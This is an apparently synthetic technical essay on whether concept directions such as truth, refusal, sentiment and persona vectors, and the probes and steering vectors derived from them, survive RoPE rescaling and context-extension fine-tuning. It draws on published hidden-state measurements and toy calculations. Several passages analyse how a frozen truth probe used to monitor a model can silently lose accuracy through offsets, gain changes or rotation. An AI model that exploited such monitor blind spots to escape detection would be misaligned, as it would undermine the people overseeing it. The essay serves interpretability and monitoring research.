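# Whether concept directions survive context-extension fine-tuning of language models

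## What concept directions are and how a context window is extended

A large language model converts each token of its input (a short word or a piece of one) into a list of several thousand numbers, and its layers revise that list in turn before the model predicts the next token. Some concepts correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. For example, the lists for true statements lie, on average, further along one direction than the lists for false statements. If an engineer shifts the lists along another direction, a chat model refuses requests that it would otherwise answer. These are called concept directions, and researchers use them both to monitor models and to change their behaviour.

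Researchers estimate a concept direction in a particular model, but developers keep revising their models. One such revision is context extension, in which the developer changes how the model encodes token positions and then trains it further, so that it can handle inputs longer than its old context window (the longest input it accepts).

A team might have two tools for a model with a context window of 8,192 tokens (8K): a truth probe, which flags statements that the model's internal states mark as false, and a steering vector that makes the model less sycophantic. The developer then ships a 128K version. The number of layers and the width of the vectors have not changed, so the old probe and steering vector load without an error and may well produce plausible numbers. The directions could still be intact, they could have rotated, or the team might have to estimate them again from scratch.

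No published study appears to compare truth, refusal, sentiment and persona directions before and after context extension alone. The closest evidence covers how similar a model's hidden states remain after extension, how well probes trained on older models worked on newer releases with different position settings, and how well directions transferred under other kinds of fine-tuning.

### Directions, probes and steering vectors

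Language models of the transformer type keep one running vector at each token position, and every layer adds its output to that vector. This is the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write a layer as two additions:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ(next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the vector at position i. It starts as the token's embedding, a fixed vector looked up for that word piece. Attn is the attention step, the only step that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time. The hidden state, written h below, is the value of the residual stream at a chosen layer and position.

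The simplest way to get a concept direction is a difference in means. One collects hidden states for examples with the concept and for examples without it, averages each group and subtracts:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Arditi and colleagues point out that both the direction and the length of this vector carry information, since its length is the distance between the two class averages.

A linear probe turns a hidden state h into a score, p(h) = σ(w·h + c), where w is a vector of weights, c is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Logistic regression is one way to fit w. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) instead set w equal to the difference in means, v. For new data of the same kind as the training data, they use a corrected version, σ(vᵀΣ⁻¹h), where Σ is the covariance of the hidden states around their class averages. The correction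 gives less weight to directions in which the data vary a lot for unrelated reasons. However, an update to the model can change Σ even if v stays the same, so the corrected probe may become less accurate.

Steering uses the same vector to intervene. During generation one replaces h with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. Arditi and colleagues use α = 1, add the vector at the layer it came from, and do so at every token position. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, varied α between −5 and 5 for an altruism vector. At α = 3 the model gave away up to $55 of its $100 in a sharing game, against $15 without steering, but its answers lost coherence towards the extremes, so they kept most of their analysis within ±3. A usable α therefore depends on how large the hidden states are. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, scale their steering vectors to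 the average length of the residual stream at the layer in question.

### How the four directions were first extracted

To find a direction for truth, Marks and Tegmark wrote sets of short, uncontroversial statements from fixed templates, such as one saying that a given city is in a given country. Half of the statements were false. They ran models of the LLaMA-2 family on the statements and recorded the residual stream at the closing punctuation mark, because swapping hidden states between prompts had shown that the states there affect whether the model labels a statement as true. They then subtracted the average for the false statements from the average for the true ones to get the direction.

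To find a direction for refusal, Arditi and colleagues computed the difference in means between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and every chat-template position after the instruction. They then used a smaller validation set to pick the single most effective vector. However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal.

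In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) inserted positive or negative adjectives and verbs into a one-line film review and recorded the residual stream of GPT-2 and Pythia models at the adjective. They derived a sentiment direction with each of five methods, including mean difference and logistic regression. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a single direction may not capture all of sentiment.

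The persona recipe comes from a 2025 paper by Chen and others (not the Chen of position interpolation, below), and Sun and Zhang follow it closely. It prompts the model to show a trait and then its opposite, and uses a second model to grade the answers. It then averages the hidden states over all tokens of each answer that passes, and subtracts the average for the opposite from the average for the trait. Lu and colleagues used similar methods to compute vectors for 275 roles, from "jester" to "consultant", and *Persona Matters* (2026) applied the recipe with 20 questions per trait and a filter that drops incoherent answers.

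These recipes sample the residual stream at different token positions. When a sentiment direction is taken from an adjective six words into a prompt, attention has only a few earlier tokens to draw on. A direction taken at a full stop depends on attention having already gathered the meaning of the whole sentence. Tigges and colleagues found that sentiment is gathered in this way too, and that their models store part of it at commas and other neutral tokens. A persona vector is an average over an entire answer that the model writes itself, so an updated model may produce different text as well as different hidden states. A change to attention would therefore probably not affect all four directions equally, though this is an inference from the recipes and nobody has measured it for context extension.

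GPT-2 is outside the scope of this question because it uses a learned vector for each absolute position, and the extension methods below all modify a different position-encoding scheme.

### Rotary position embedding

In the attention step, the model computes three vectors for each position, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the residual stream by matrices. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much weight the first gives to the second, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. On its own, this calculation does not depend on word order.

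Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced rotary position embedding, or RoPE, to supply the order. It splits each query and each key into d/2 pairs of numbers, where d is the width of one attention head (one of the parallel units within an attention step), and treats every pair as a point in a plane. At position m it turns pair i by the angle mθᵢ, with

θᵢ = b^(−2i/d),  i = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1

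The base b is 10,000 in the original design. (Su and colleagues number the pairs from 1, which gives the same set of frequencies.) When a query at position m meets a key at position n, pair i contributes

|q||k| cos(φ + (m − n)θᵢ)

to the score, where |q| and |k| are the lengths of the two points and φ is the angle between them before any turning. Only the distance m − n matters.

The pairs turn at very different speeds. With d = 128 and b = 10⁴, pair 0 turns by 1 radian per token and completes a circle in about six tokens. Pair 32 turns by 0.01 radian per token and takes about 630 tokens, while pair 63, the slowest, takes about 54,000. Over an 8K window, the slowest pair turns only about 54 degrees, and 14 of the 64 pairs do not complete a single turn. If the model is given 128K tokens without modification, those slow pairs reach angles that never occurred in training.

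In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) report that LLaMA 7B's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rises from about 7 to over 1,000 when the input exceeds the context window. Plain fine-tuning on longer text extended the effective window only from 2,048 tokens to 2,560 after more than 10,000 training batches.

RoPE rotates the queries and keys inside each attention head, but not the values or the residual stream. Changing the rotary angles therefore does not by itself rotate a concept direction. It changes which earlier tokens receive attention, and so what each layer adds to the residual stream. A concept direction can move only through this effect or through the training that follows.

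### Ways to slow the rotation

RoPE rescaling is any change to the rotary angles that fits longer inputs into the range the model was trained on. The amount of extension is usually given as the ratio s = L′/L of the new window length to the old, which is 16 for the team with the 8K model. The methods differ mainly in which pairs of dimensions they rotate more slowly.

Position interpolation, proposed by Chen and colleagues, replaces position m with m/s. With s = 16, the last token of a 128K input gets the angles that belonged to position 8,192, and every pair rotates 16 times more slowly. Nearby positions become hard to tell apart in the fast pairs. In pair 0, for example, neighbouring tokens used to differ by 1 radian and now differ by 1/16 radian. Chen and colleagues reported good perplexity at s = 16, but *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) later put the practical limit of earlier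 fine-tunes with this method at roughly s = 8.

A second method leaves m unchanged and raises the base b. Because b has the exponent −2i/d, pair 0 rotates at the same speed as before, and pairs with higher i slow down more. In a head with d = 128, pair 32 has the exponent −1/2, so raising the base from 10⁴ to 10⁶ lowers θ from 0.01 to 0.001. For two tokens 100 positions apart, the angle falls from 1 radian to 0.1. If the query and key pointed the same way in that plane before rotation, the pair's contribution to the attention score rises from 54% of its maximum to 99.5%, which is nearly what it would be for adjacent tokens.

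Peng and colleagues say developers usually have to find a good base by trial. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) derives a lower bound on the base for each target length. A model whose base is below this bound can keep a low perplexity on long text yet fail to retrieve information from far back in it.

YaRN sorts the pairs by how many full turns they make within the old window, r = L/λᵢ, where λᵢ = 2π/θᵢ is the number of tokens per turn. Pairs with r above 32 keep their speed. Those with r below 1 slow by the full factor s, exactly as in position interpolation. In between, a ramp γ = (r − 1)/31 mixes the two:

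θᵢ′ = (1 − γ)θᵢ/s + γθᵢ

Peng and colleagues recommend the limits 1 and 32 for the Llama family. For the 8K model with s = 16, these limits leave 26 of the 64 pairs unchanged, slow 14 fully and put 24 on the ramp. Pair 32 makes 13 turns in the old window, so its θ drops from 0.01 to about 0.0043.

YaRN also multiplies all attention scores by a constant before they become weights. The recommended formula, √(1/t) = 0.1 ln(s) + 1, gives a multiplier 1/t of about 1.63 at s = 16. Multiplying the scores by more than 1 makes attention more concentrated. The multiplier affects every pair, including the 26 whose speed has not changed.

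*LongRoPE* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed rule with a computer search. An evolutionary algorithm tries slowdown factors between 1 and 1.25s for each pair, never giving a slower pair a smaller factor than a faster one, and keeps the set with the lowest perplexity on a few long documents. The search also chooses how many tokens at the start of the input, from 0 to 256, keep their original angles, because those tokens receive a lot of attention. Ding and colleagues' conference poster lists the 128K versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 models among the method's uses.

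For a head with d = 128, an old window of 8,192 tokens and an original base of 10⁴, the turning slows by the following factors.

| Method | Pair 0 (fastest) | Pair 32 | Pair 63 (slowest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation, s = 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Base raised to 10⁶ | 1 | 10 | 93 |
| YaRN, s = 16 | 1 | 2.3 | 16 |
| LongRoPE, s = 16 | found by search, 1 to 20 | found by search, 1 to 20 | found by search, 1 to 20 |

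Most truth, refusal and sentiment prompts are a few dozen tokens long, well inside the old window, but extension can still affect them. Position interpolation changes the angle between any two tokens, however short the text. A larger base and ordinary YaRN also change it for many of the dimension pairs that RoPE rotates.

Some models, however, adjust the rescaling to the input's length. Peng and colleagues describe dynamic scaling, which keeps s at 1 until the input is longer than the original window. Ding and colleagues run a second search for inputs under 8K. The successor to their method, LongRoPE2, trains on short samples with the original RoPE and on long samples with the rescaled one, according to the survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026). If a model restores the original angles for short inputs, any change in a direction measured on short prompts must come from the weights.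 The team with the truth probe would need to know whether its model does this.

### The further training

After the rescaling, developers continue training on ordinary text with the same next-token objective but longer sequences. The amount of training varies. Chen and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps, or about 0.5 billion tokens for an 8K window and about 4 billion for 32K. Peng and colleagues needed 400 steps of 64 segments, each 64K tokens long. That is about 1.7 billion tokens, which they estimate is less than roughly 0.1% of the original training data.

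Developers who build the extension into the training of a new model devote a larger share of training to it. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes extending the window from 4K to 32K tokens while raising the base from 50,000 to 1,000,000. That phase took about 9% of all training steps, and half of its data still consisted of texts under 4,096 tokens. *Beyond Real* (December 2025) reports a similar share for a smaller research model with 1.5 billion parameters, which was trained on 50 billion tokens at 4K and then on 5 billion at 32K.

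A light extension may leave concept directions unchanged. Chen and colleagues found that the choice of training text made little difference, and suggest that the model is only adapting to the new window, not acquiring new knowledge. On 2,048-token inputs, the perplexity of LLaMA 7B was 7.20 before extension and between 7.11 and 7.23 afterwards, depending on the size of the new window.

Perplexity measures a model's outputs, so perplexity figures alone cannot settle how far any concept direction moved. The residual stream has no privileged axes, as Tigges and colleagues note, so a model could in principle make the same predictions after all its internal vectors had rotated together, provided that the later layers had rotated with them. The training objective does not require a concept to keep its old direction. Such a wholesale rotation is unlikely when fine-tuning takes only a thousand small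 steps from the original weights, but there is more room for one when it uses a tenth of the training budget.

### What can happen to a direction

The original model is the model before extension, and the extended model is the model after it. A direction is native to the model in which it was estimated and transferred when it is used in the other. A frozen probe is fitted on the original model and applied unchanged to the extended one. Let v₀ = μ₀⁺ − μ₀⁻ be the native direction of the original model and v₁ = μ₁⁺ − μ₁⁻ that of the extended model, both computed from the same examples at the same layer and position.

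If v₁ and v₀ agree and the class averages have not moved, the direction is unchanged and the old tools work as before. The class difference may instead keep its direction and change its length, so that v₁ = gv₀ with a gain g other than 1. Or both averages may shift by the same amount, an offset, which leaves v₁ equal to v₀ but moves every score up or down. The direction has rotated if the angle φ between the two vectors is larger than the error of estimation can explain, where

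cos φ = v₀·v₁ / (|v₀||v₁|)

The team counts a concept direction as lost if no linear probe separates the two classes in the extended model, even a probe newly fitted to that model. The information might still survive in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

A small calculation shows how these cases affect a probe's measured performance. Suppose a truth probe's scores on the original model average −2 for false statements and +2 for true ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group and a threshold at 0. Suppose also that the standard deviation stays at 1 in every direction. AUROC is the probability that a random true statement scores above a random false one. The operating point is the pair of rates at the chosen threshold: the share of true statements that pass (the true-positive rate) and the share of false statements that pass (the false-positive rate).

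| Outcome | AUROC, frozen probe | True-positive and false-positive rates, frozen probe | AUROC, new native probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.998 | 98% and 2% | 0.998 |
| Offset of +2 | 0.998 | nearly 100% and 50% | 0.998 |
| Gain of 0.5 | 0.92 | 84% and 16% | 0.92 |
| Rotation by 60° | 0.92 | 84% and 16% | 0.998 |
| Lost | 0.5 | 50% and 50% | 0.5 |

An offset leaves the AUROC unchanged, but half of all false statements now pass the threshold, so a team that checks only the AUROC would miss the fault. The gain of 0.5 and the rotation by 60 degrees produce identical figures for the frozen probe, because cos 60° is 0.5 and the old axis picks up only half of the class difference in either case. They need different repairs, because a new native probe recovers the full separation after a rotation but does no better than the old one after a loss of gain, which moves the classes themselves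 closer together. Real updates can mix these changes.

An offset matters less for steering, because the vector is added to the hidden state wherever it is. If the gain doubles, the old αv₀ covers only half as much of the gap between the classes, and the team would have to raise α. After a 60-degree rotation, αv₀ has a component of half its length along the new native direction and a component of 87% of its length at right angles to it, which alters whatever else the model stores there.

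A direction can also work for reading a concept but not for steering the model. A probe depends only on the hidden states at its own layer, but a steering vector's effect depends on how later layers process it, and the further training changes those layers too. Marks and Tegmark found that, within a single model, similarly accurate probes had directions that differed in how strongly they affected its outputs. A truth probe that passes its test on the 128K model is therefore no evidence that the steering vector still works.

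## How context extension changes hidden states

Context extension changes a model's attention weights through RoPE rescaling and its parameters through further training. Neither change acts directly on a concept direction, and there are good reasons to expect a direction to survive both. Published measurements of hidden states support this expectation but are too coarse to confirm it.

### Why a direction could survive

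RoPE acts on queries and keys, not on the residual stream, and rescaling does not change that. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking RoPE Scaling in Quantized LLM* that the rescaled operation is still a pure rotation, so queries and keys keep their lengths. Because RoPE does not act on values, rescaling without any training leaves a token's value vector unchanged for the same input. It changes only the vector's weight in the average that the head's output matrix carries into the residual stream.

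The further training then starts from the old weights. These fix the coordinates of the residual stream, because the embeddings and output matrices write a concept along a certain direction and later layers read along it. The wholesale rotation mentioned earlier would leave the predictions the same (apart from complications in the normalisation layers), so the training loss has no gradient towards it, and plain gradient descent would not produce it. Adam, the optimiser most developers use, could drift a little that way because it scales the step for each weight separately.

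There is some indirect evidence that extended models keep the original model's concept directions. In *LongReD*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) extended Llama-3-8B from 8K to 32K tokens and averaged the weights of the original and extended models. If the two models had stored their concepts along different directions, the averaged model should have performed much worse than either. It scored 65.9 on general benchmarks, against 65.4 for the extended model and 68.2 for the original. On RULER, a test of long-text processing, it scored 83.4, slightly above the extended model's 82.8.

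Another version of the model, extended by training only its attention blocks, reached 85.9 on RULER even though its MLPs, which hold most of the parameters, did not change. Since those MLPs still read and write along the old directions, the attention blocks had to keep working in the old coordinates.

*Retrieval heads* are the few attention heads that copy facts out of long inputs. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) compares Llama-2-7B, which has a 4K context window, with a version extended to 80K. It reports that both models use the same retrieval heads.

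In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) removed the position encoding, RoPE, from a SmolLM model with 360 million parameters and trained it further. The model recovered over 95% of its benchmark performance within 5 billion tokens, less than 1% of its original training. However, none of these experiments measured a concept direction, and individual directions can move even if a model keeps its attention heads and its benchmark scores.

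### How rescaling changes the attention output

Let aⱼ be the weight that a head gives to position j, and let oⱼ be the vector that position j contributes, after the output matrix. Primes mark the extended model. The change in the head's output splits exactly into two sums:

Σ aⱼ′oⱼ′ − Σ aⱼoⱼ = Σ (aⱼ′ − aⱼ)oⱼ + Σ aⱼ′(oⱼ′ − oⱼ)

The sum with (aⱼ′ − aⱼ) is the effect of new attention weights on old contributions, and the sum with (oⱼ′ − oⱼ) is the effect of new contributions. Immediately after rescaling, the contributions in the first layer are unchanged, so the second sum is zero there. In later layers the contributions differ even without training, because the hidden states those layers receive have changed. Training then changes the attention weights and contributions in every layer.

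The attention weights sum to 1 both before and after context extension, so the differences aⱼ′ − aⱼ sum to 0. Any component that all positions contribute equally therefore cancels out, and the changed weights affect the output only through differences between the tokens' contributions.

*AdaRoPE* (2026) extends models from an 8K to a 64K context window by tuning only the rotary frequencies and scaling parameters, with the rest of the network frozen, on as few as 100 samples. In such a model, any shift in a concept direction must come from changes in attention.

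Rescaling affects some attention heads more than others. Gelberg and colleagues distinguish *positional heads*, which attend by relative position (to the previous token, say), from *semantic heads*, which attend by content. Positional heads mostly use the fast-turning pairs of dimensions and semantic heads the slow ones, and *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) also supports this association. Every rescaling method has to slow the slow pairs by about the full extension factor. When Gelberg and colleagues applied YaRN with s = 2 to Qwen2.5-0.5B, the average attention profile of a positional head hardly changed, but in a semantic head, on a long text with one relevant fact, a substantial amount of attention moved between tokens around that fact. Truth, refusal and sentiment depend on content, so semantic heads are probably the ones that matter for them.

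*Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs* (2024) reports that LLaMa-2-13B's attention patterns fluctuate on inputs beyond the trained length, but return to their original form under position interpolation, YaRN and NTK scaling (a rule for raising the base). This is compatible with the previous finding, despite the apparent disagreement. The overall profile of attention over distance can look the same while one head moves weight from one word to its neighbour, and a concept direction depends on which words a head attends to.

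The effect also depends on distance. For Llama-3-8B, which has 64 pairs per head, the table shows what happens when the base is raised from 500,000 to 20 million, as Dong and colleagues did for their 32K model. It gives cos(Δθ), the factor by which the rotation scales a pair's contribution to the attention score when the query and key initially point the same way.

| Pair and distance | Old base | New base |
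|---|---|---|
| Pair 16, 20 tokens | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Pair 48, 20 tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pair 48, 8,000 tokens | 0.91 | 1.00 |

In a truth prompt of a few dozen tokens, the slowest pairs barely rotate, so slowing them further makes no difference. A larger base affects such a prompt through the moderately fast pairs. Over thousands of tokens, it also affects the slow pairs and the semantic heads that rely on them. Hidden-state changes measured on long documents may therefore be larger or smaller than those in a short prompt.

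Quantised models, whose weights are rounded to a few bits to save memory, may react more strongly to context extension. Qiao and colleagues found that with YaRN or NTK scaling at s = 8 and no further training, Llama-2-7B kept a stable perplexity at ordinary precision, but quantised versions degraded sharply. They argue that interpolation enlarges the rare, very large coordinates in the hidden states, which then fit badly into the quantiser's fixed range. If a team extended and quantised a model in the same release, it would be hard to tell which change moved a concept direction.

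### A toy attention head

A head with two tokens to choose from is enough to show how altered attention can rotate a direction. Suppose that a head at the end of a statement can attend to one content token and to the token that marks the start of the text. The content token scores 2cos(Δθ) with Δθ = 1, which is 1.081. The start token scores 1 throughout. The softmax function, which turns scores into weights, gives the content token

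e^1.081 / (e^1.081 + e^1) = 0.520

Fourfold position interpolation cuts Δθ to 0.25. The content token's score rises to 1.938 and its weight to 0.719.

Now suppose that the content token carries the concept. Between true and false statements its contribution differs by a vector u of length 1. The start token contributes the same thing in both classes. The rest of the network adds a class difference r, also of length 1 and perpendicular to u, which rescaling leaves alone. The difference in means is then

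v₀ = 0.520u + r before, and v₁ = 0.719u + r after.

The cosine between the old and new directions is 0.990, so the direction has turned by about 8 degrees, and it is 9% longer. With a probe frozen along v₀, the two classes would be about 8% further apart than before, because the extra u has a component along the old direction. The concept is intact in this model, but the head gives more weight to one of the concept's two parts.

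The result depends on the method. YaRN does not slow the fastest-rotating pair. When attention uses that pair and the content token is the immediate neighbour, YaRN's general multiplier on attention scores, about 1.30 for s = 4, raises the attention weight only from 0.520 to 0.526, and the direction turns by a fraction of a degree.

How far the direction turns also depends on where the model represents the concept. If r pointed along u, the direction would become longer without turning. If the start token carried the same class difference as the content token, moving attention between them would change nothing, so a concept that the model stores redundantly at several tokens should be more robust than one that depends on a single word. As long as the contributions stay fixed, the direction would turn by at most 17.5 degrees one way, if all of the attention moved to the content token, and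 27.5 degrees the other way, if none remained there.

Llama-3-8B has 1,024 attention heads in 32 layers, and each layer's output feeds the next. The small changes in direction could add up or largely cancel, and the toy head doesn't show which.

### Shifts that both classes share

The start token's weight in the toy head falls from 0.480 to 0.281. If the token contributes the same vector k for every statement, both class averages shift by −0.199k. This is the offset described earlier, and subtracting one average from the other cancels it, so the direction stays the same and only the probe scores change. Such shifts can be large in real models because the first few tokens attract a lot of attention and contribute nearly the same thing to every text.

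Dong, Li and colleagues isolated a shared component of this kind in an earlier paper, *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024). They averaged the hidden states at each position t over some 32,000 texts. This averages out whatever is specific to one text and leaves the *positional vector* pₜ. Each hidden state is then pₜ plus a part that reflects the content.

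Positional vectors depend heavily on the first few tokens. In Llama-3-8B, those tokens received an average attention score of 0.467 within the context window. When Dong and colleagues removed the position-specific part of the values at the first four tokens, perplexity rose from 6.7 to over 1,000. Removing it at tokens 32 to 256 had almost no effect.

They also examined positional vectors on inputs longer than the context window. In Llama-3-8B without rescaling, the vectors at twice the window length had a cosine of only 0.30 with those inside the window. They then applied dynamic NTK scaling, without training, to a 1.1-billion-parameter version of TinyLlama with a 2K window. At 4K tokens, the sequence of positional vectors was stretched by a factor of 2.05, and each vector closely matched one from inside the original window, with an average cosine of 0.99. At 8K, the factor was 3.75, the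 cosine was 0.96, and perplexity had begun to rise. The rescaling experiments cover only small models that the authors trained themselves, and dynamic scaling does not alter short inputs.

If larger extended models behave the same way, a frozen probe's offset at position t should be roughly its offset at position t/s in the original model. With s = 4, a threshold that suited the original model at position 1,000 might then suit the extended one at position 4,000.

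The positional vectors cancel only if the activations for both classes come from the same positions. Suppose the harmful instructions in a refusal dataset are longer on average than the harmless ones. The difference in means then contains a positional difference as well as refusal, and context extension can change the positional difference even if the model represents refusal exactly as before. Persona vectors can have the same problem, since they average over whole answers and the answers that show a trait may be longer than the others.

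### How similar the hidden states remain

*LongReD* has the most direct measurements of what extension does to hidden states. Dong and colleagues ran original and extended versions of Llama-3-8B on 1,000 test samples from SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of web pages, books and code. Each sample was 8,192 tokens long, the same length as the original window. They computed the cosine between the two models' hidden states at every position and averaged the results. They did this once after changing the RoPE base and again after further training.

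They trained the 32K and 128K models on 1 billion tokens each. The company Gradient AI made the 262K model by extending the chat version of Llama-3-8B. The table also gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attention distributions, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.

| Extended model | New base | Cosine, before → after training | Attention divergence (×10⁻⁵), before → after |
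|---|---|---|---|
| 32K | 2 × 10⁷ | 0.92 → 0.95 | 3.51 → 1.51 |
| 128K | 10⁸ | 0.83 → 0.94 | 6.74 → 1.68 |
| 262K, chat version | 2.8 × 10⁸ | 0.76 → 0.91 | 8.75 → 2.50 |

The figures before training show the effect of altered attention alone, because no parameter has changed yet. Training then brings the hidden states closer to the original ones, closing over a third of the gap to a cosine similarity of 1 in the 32K model and more than 60% of it in the other two. On the whole, the parameter changes compensate for the attention changes rather than adding to the damage. A concept direction would probably look worse after rescaling alone than in the finished model, although nobody seems to have checked.

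The divergences are best used to compare rows. If 3.51 × 10⁻⁵ were the average divergence per position, as the paper's formula implies, then by Pinsker's inequality less than half a percent of the attention weight could have moved. Such a small shift is hard to reconcile with a cosine of 0.92. Averaging again over the thousands of tokens that receive attention would explain such small divergences, but the formula does not include that step.

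The compensation happens early in training. Dong and colleagues saved the 32K model at intervals and found that its scores on short-text benchmarks recovered mostly within the first 32 steps, or roughly 65 million tokens. The scores then slowly declined, which Dong and colleagues attribute to *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of old abilities while a network trains on new data. Replacing half of the long training texts with 8K-token texts reduced the losses. Accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, was 78.2% with this mix and 74.1% without it. Some of the damage therefore comes from the training data and has little to do with RoPE.

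The forgetting was also uneven across tasks. After the 32K recipe that gave an average cosine of 0.95, the model kept 96% of its original score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell from 34.8 to 14.0. Some concept directions might likewise change much more than others at the same average cosine.

### The link to performance

Dong and colleagues then compared 15 extended models and asked whether those with more similar hidden states had kept more of their MMLU score. They trained 12 of these themselves, on 256 million tokens per extension step. A selection:

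| Extension of Llama-3-8B | Cosine | MMLU score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Base 5 × 10⁶, to 32K | 0.943 | 96.0% |
| Base 5 × 10⁸, to 32K | 0.924 | 94.0% |
| Base 5 × 10²⁰, to 32K | 0.856 | 87.2% |
| Position interpolation, s = 4 | 0.917 | 94.0% |
| Position interpolation, s = 16 | 0.862 | 86.6% |
| Base 5 × 10⁹, to 128K in four doublings | 0.901 | 88.3% |

Across all 15 models, the correlation is about 0.95. Dong and colleagues conclude that the shift in hidden states is a significant cause of the lost performance. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, because a more drastic rescaling could lower the cosine and the score independently. The fit is also imperfect. Gradient AI's version with a window of about a million tokens has a cosine of 0.900, almost the same as the last model in the table, yet it kept 91.1% of its score.

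The paper also includes a proof meant to show that larger bases cause larger changes in attention. The proof derives only an upper bound on the change, which rises with the base. This bound stays above zero even when the base does not change, so it is a poor guide to the actual size of the effect. The measured cosines, which fall steadily as the base increases, are better evidence.

A stronger test is to force the hidden states back towards the original ones and see whether performance returns. LongReD does this with *restoration distillation*, which combines three training objectives. The first is ordinary training on long texts. The second uses texts of 1,024 tokens and trains the model to match the original model's hidden states at the last layer and the few where attention has diverged most. The third uses 8K-token texts with position numbers that skip ahead to cover the whole new window,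 and trains the model to match the last-layer states that the original model produces with ordinary numbering.

The short-text average in the next table covers 17 benchmarks.

| Model | Short-text average | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 55.2 | – |
| 32K, long texts only | 51.0 | 82.8 |
| 32K, mixed texts without distillation | 45.9 | 85.0 |
| 32K, LongReD | 54.9 | 85.0 |
| 128K, long texts only | 50.1 | 69.7 |
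| 128K, LongReD | 54.0 | 64.9 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 51.1 | – |
| Mistral-7B, 128K, long texts only | 40.7 | 44.6 |
| Mistral-7B, 128K, LongReD | 46.3 | 58.4 |

At 32K, the method preserves 99.4% of the original average score on short texts, compared with 92.5% for training on long texts only. At 128K, however, it lowers the Llama model's RULER score. Choosing the skipped positions in another way reduces that loss, giving scores of 68.4 on RULER and 53.9 on short texts.

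The model trained on mixed texts without distillation should be the fairest comparison because it was trained on the same data as the distilled model, but its average is low mainly because it scored 0.9 on SQuAD and 0.2 on DROP, two reading-comprehension tests on which the original model scored 72.1 and 53.2. It did well on TriviaQA and BoolQ, so it had probably stopped giving answers in the expected format. The comparison with long-text training is more informative, but those models differ in their training data as well as in the use of distillation. The distillation results therefore support a causal role for hidden-state drift without quite isolating it.

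Restoring too much of the original hidden states can also hurt long-context performance. Lengthening the distillation texts from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens cut the 32K model's RULER score from 85.0 to 75.5, and matching all layers instead of six cut it to 81.5. With the longer texts, the positional vectors changed abruptly at the edge of the old window. Some of the change in hidden states therefore seems necessary for the model to use the longer window well.

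LongReD would probably also keep concept directions closer to their old positions, but Dong and colleagues did not test any. Their objective rewards high cosine similarity and ignores the length of the hidden states, so the gain of a direction could still change.

The paper limits its findings to light extension, with at most a few billion tokens of training. It notes that developers who trained on more than 100 billion tokens found some short-text abilities largely unaffected or even improved. In such models, which include many commercial long-context models, the hidden states may have moved further without hurting performance, so the link between cosine similarity and MMLU scores might not hold.

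### What a cosine of 0.95 leaves open

Even a cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees. If a hidden state keeps its length, it moves by √(2 − 2 × 0.95) = 0.32 times that length. For the 262K model, where the cosine is 0.91, it moves by 0.42 times its length.

The effect of this displacement on a concept direction depends on where the displacement points. Llama-3-8B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so a displacement of 0.32 in a random direction would typically have a component of only 0.32/√4096 = 0.005 along any given concept direction, and averaging over a hundred examples would shrink it further. If the displacement instead points along the concept direction for one class but not the other, it shifts the class averages relative to each other by the full 0.32. If those averages were originally 0.1 apart in the same units, the random displacement would be negligible, while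 the aligned one would be more than three times as large as the original gap.

Hidden states are also similar to one another before extension, which makes it harder to compare old states with new ones. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) compares the average cosine between hidden states with that between random vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, 95% of random pairs have a cosine below about 0.03, and the average for transformers tends to be well above this. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) traces the similarity to a handful of "rogue" dimensions that dominate the cosine between any two tokens. If extension preserves these dimensions, the cosine between old and new states will be high however much the others change.

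Suppose that a share f of the squared length belongs to a component that all hidden states share and that extension does not touch. Let ρ be the cosine between the old and new versions of everything else. With equal lengths, the overall cosine is f + (1 − f)ρ. Solving for ρ gives:

| Shared part of squared length | ρ if the overall cosine is 0.95 | ρ if it is 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.91 |
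| 50% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 80% | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.10 |

When the shared part is 90%, the part that distinguishes one text from another has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 between the original and extended models. The model may have rotated its concepts by 60 degrees, or the concepts may have kept their directions but shrunk to half their size, with unrelated variation making up the rest. Only a new native probe would distinguish these cases, as in the earlier truth-probe example. The average cosine between hidden states from unrelated texts gives a rough estimate of f, which a team can use to find the row of the table that applies to its model.

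The overall cosine could equally be 0.95 if the shared 90% moved and the rest did not. Every concept direction would then be intact, and a frozen probe would need at most a new threshold.

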